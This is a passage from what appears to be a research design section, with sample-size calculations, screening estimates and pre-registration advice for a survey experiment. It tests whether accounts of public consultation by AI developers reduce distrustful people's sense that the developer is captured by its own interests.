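| Does the account change perceived capture? | 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Does the effect differ between two equal groups? | 0.1 | 6,280 | 12,560 |
| Does the effect differ between two equal groups? | 0.05 | 25,120 | 50,240 |

The claim is about people who distrust the developer, so all 1,570 participants for each account should distrust it. Testing all five accounts would take 7,850 such people. By Pew's measure, 59% of American adults lack confidence in AI companies, so the researchers would have to screen about 13,300 adults to find them. A smaller first test could compare only accounts A and E, which differ most, with 3,140 distrustful people. If independent organisers and real power together make no difference, a company-run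 consultation is unlikely to either.

The researchers could save money by also asking about perceived capture in the earlier survey, because adjusting for those answers would reduce the sample they need. If people's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7, the sample could be roughly half as large. The researchers should publish in advance which comparison is their main one, because a trial with five accounts and several political groups allows dozens of comparisons, and some could show a difference by chance.

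A result near zero would also be useful if the trial were large enough to rule out an effect of 0.1. Developers could still hold public processes because they think users deserve a say, but they would have no grounds for claiming that these processes reduce suspicion. If account E worked and account B didn't, a company would know that asking for advice wasn't enough. It could then tell a random selection of its users how a completed process had set the rules, and ask them a month later whose interests they think the assistant serves.
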